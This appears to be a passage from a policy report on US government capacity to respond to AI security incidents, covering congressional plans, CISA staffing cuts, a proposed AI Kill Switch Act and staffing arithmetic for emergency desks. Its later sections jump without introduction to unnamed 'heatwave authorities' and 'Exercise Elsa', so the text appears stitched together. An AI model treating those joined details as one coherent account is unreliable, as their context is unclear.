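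Congress is likely to be more active on AI from January, when Democrats take control of both houses. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and propose new regulations, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws. A new House caucus, with seven Republicans among its 26 founding members (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*), also intends to respond quickly to AI security incidents by having developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers. These bipartisan briefings could help lawmakers agree on the facts, but a caucus, unlike a committee, has no power to demand evidence. Televised committee hearings, however, encourage members to look for someone to blame, and officials who expect that may become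 less open with investigators.

### Whether agencies have the staff

All of this requires staff. CISA, the US agency with the most experience of coordinating such responses, had around 3,400 workers at the start of 2025, and about 1,000 have left. The AI Kill Switch Act would nevertheless have CISA's director handle emergency shutdown orders as well. Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*, reports that three senior House Democrats want to make the agency assess its staffing needs, as military branches do. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, reports that the new Congress is also expected to examine CISA's budget cuts closely. The opinion article *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the government has to rebuild its expertise now.

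Staffing one desk around the clock takes five or six people, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee covers perhaps 32 of them after leave, sickness and training. Staffing four desks, one in each of the three heatwave authorities and one at the joint body for the person who keeps everyone informed, would take about 21. If officials were on call at home instead, each authority could manage with six people who each take one week in six alongside their normal jobs, but they would respond more slowly at night.

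Exercises use staff time too. Exercise Elsa had 108 participants, so a single day used about half a working year of staff time, not counting preparation. Few authorities could do that often, which is another argument for weekly phone calls and for tabletop exercises with only the people who would make the decisions.

The scarcest staff are those who understand how the AI systems work. If an energy regulator has only three of them, the same three will probably write the playbook, answer the phone during an emergency and explain the logs afterwards. They can reasonably do the first two jobs, and investigators will need to interview them. But someone from outside should lead the investigation so that the three aren't judging their own decisions.
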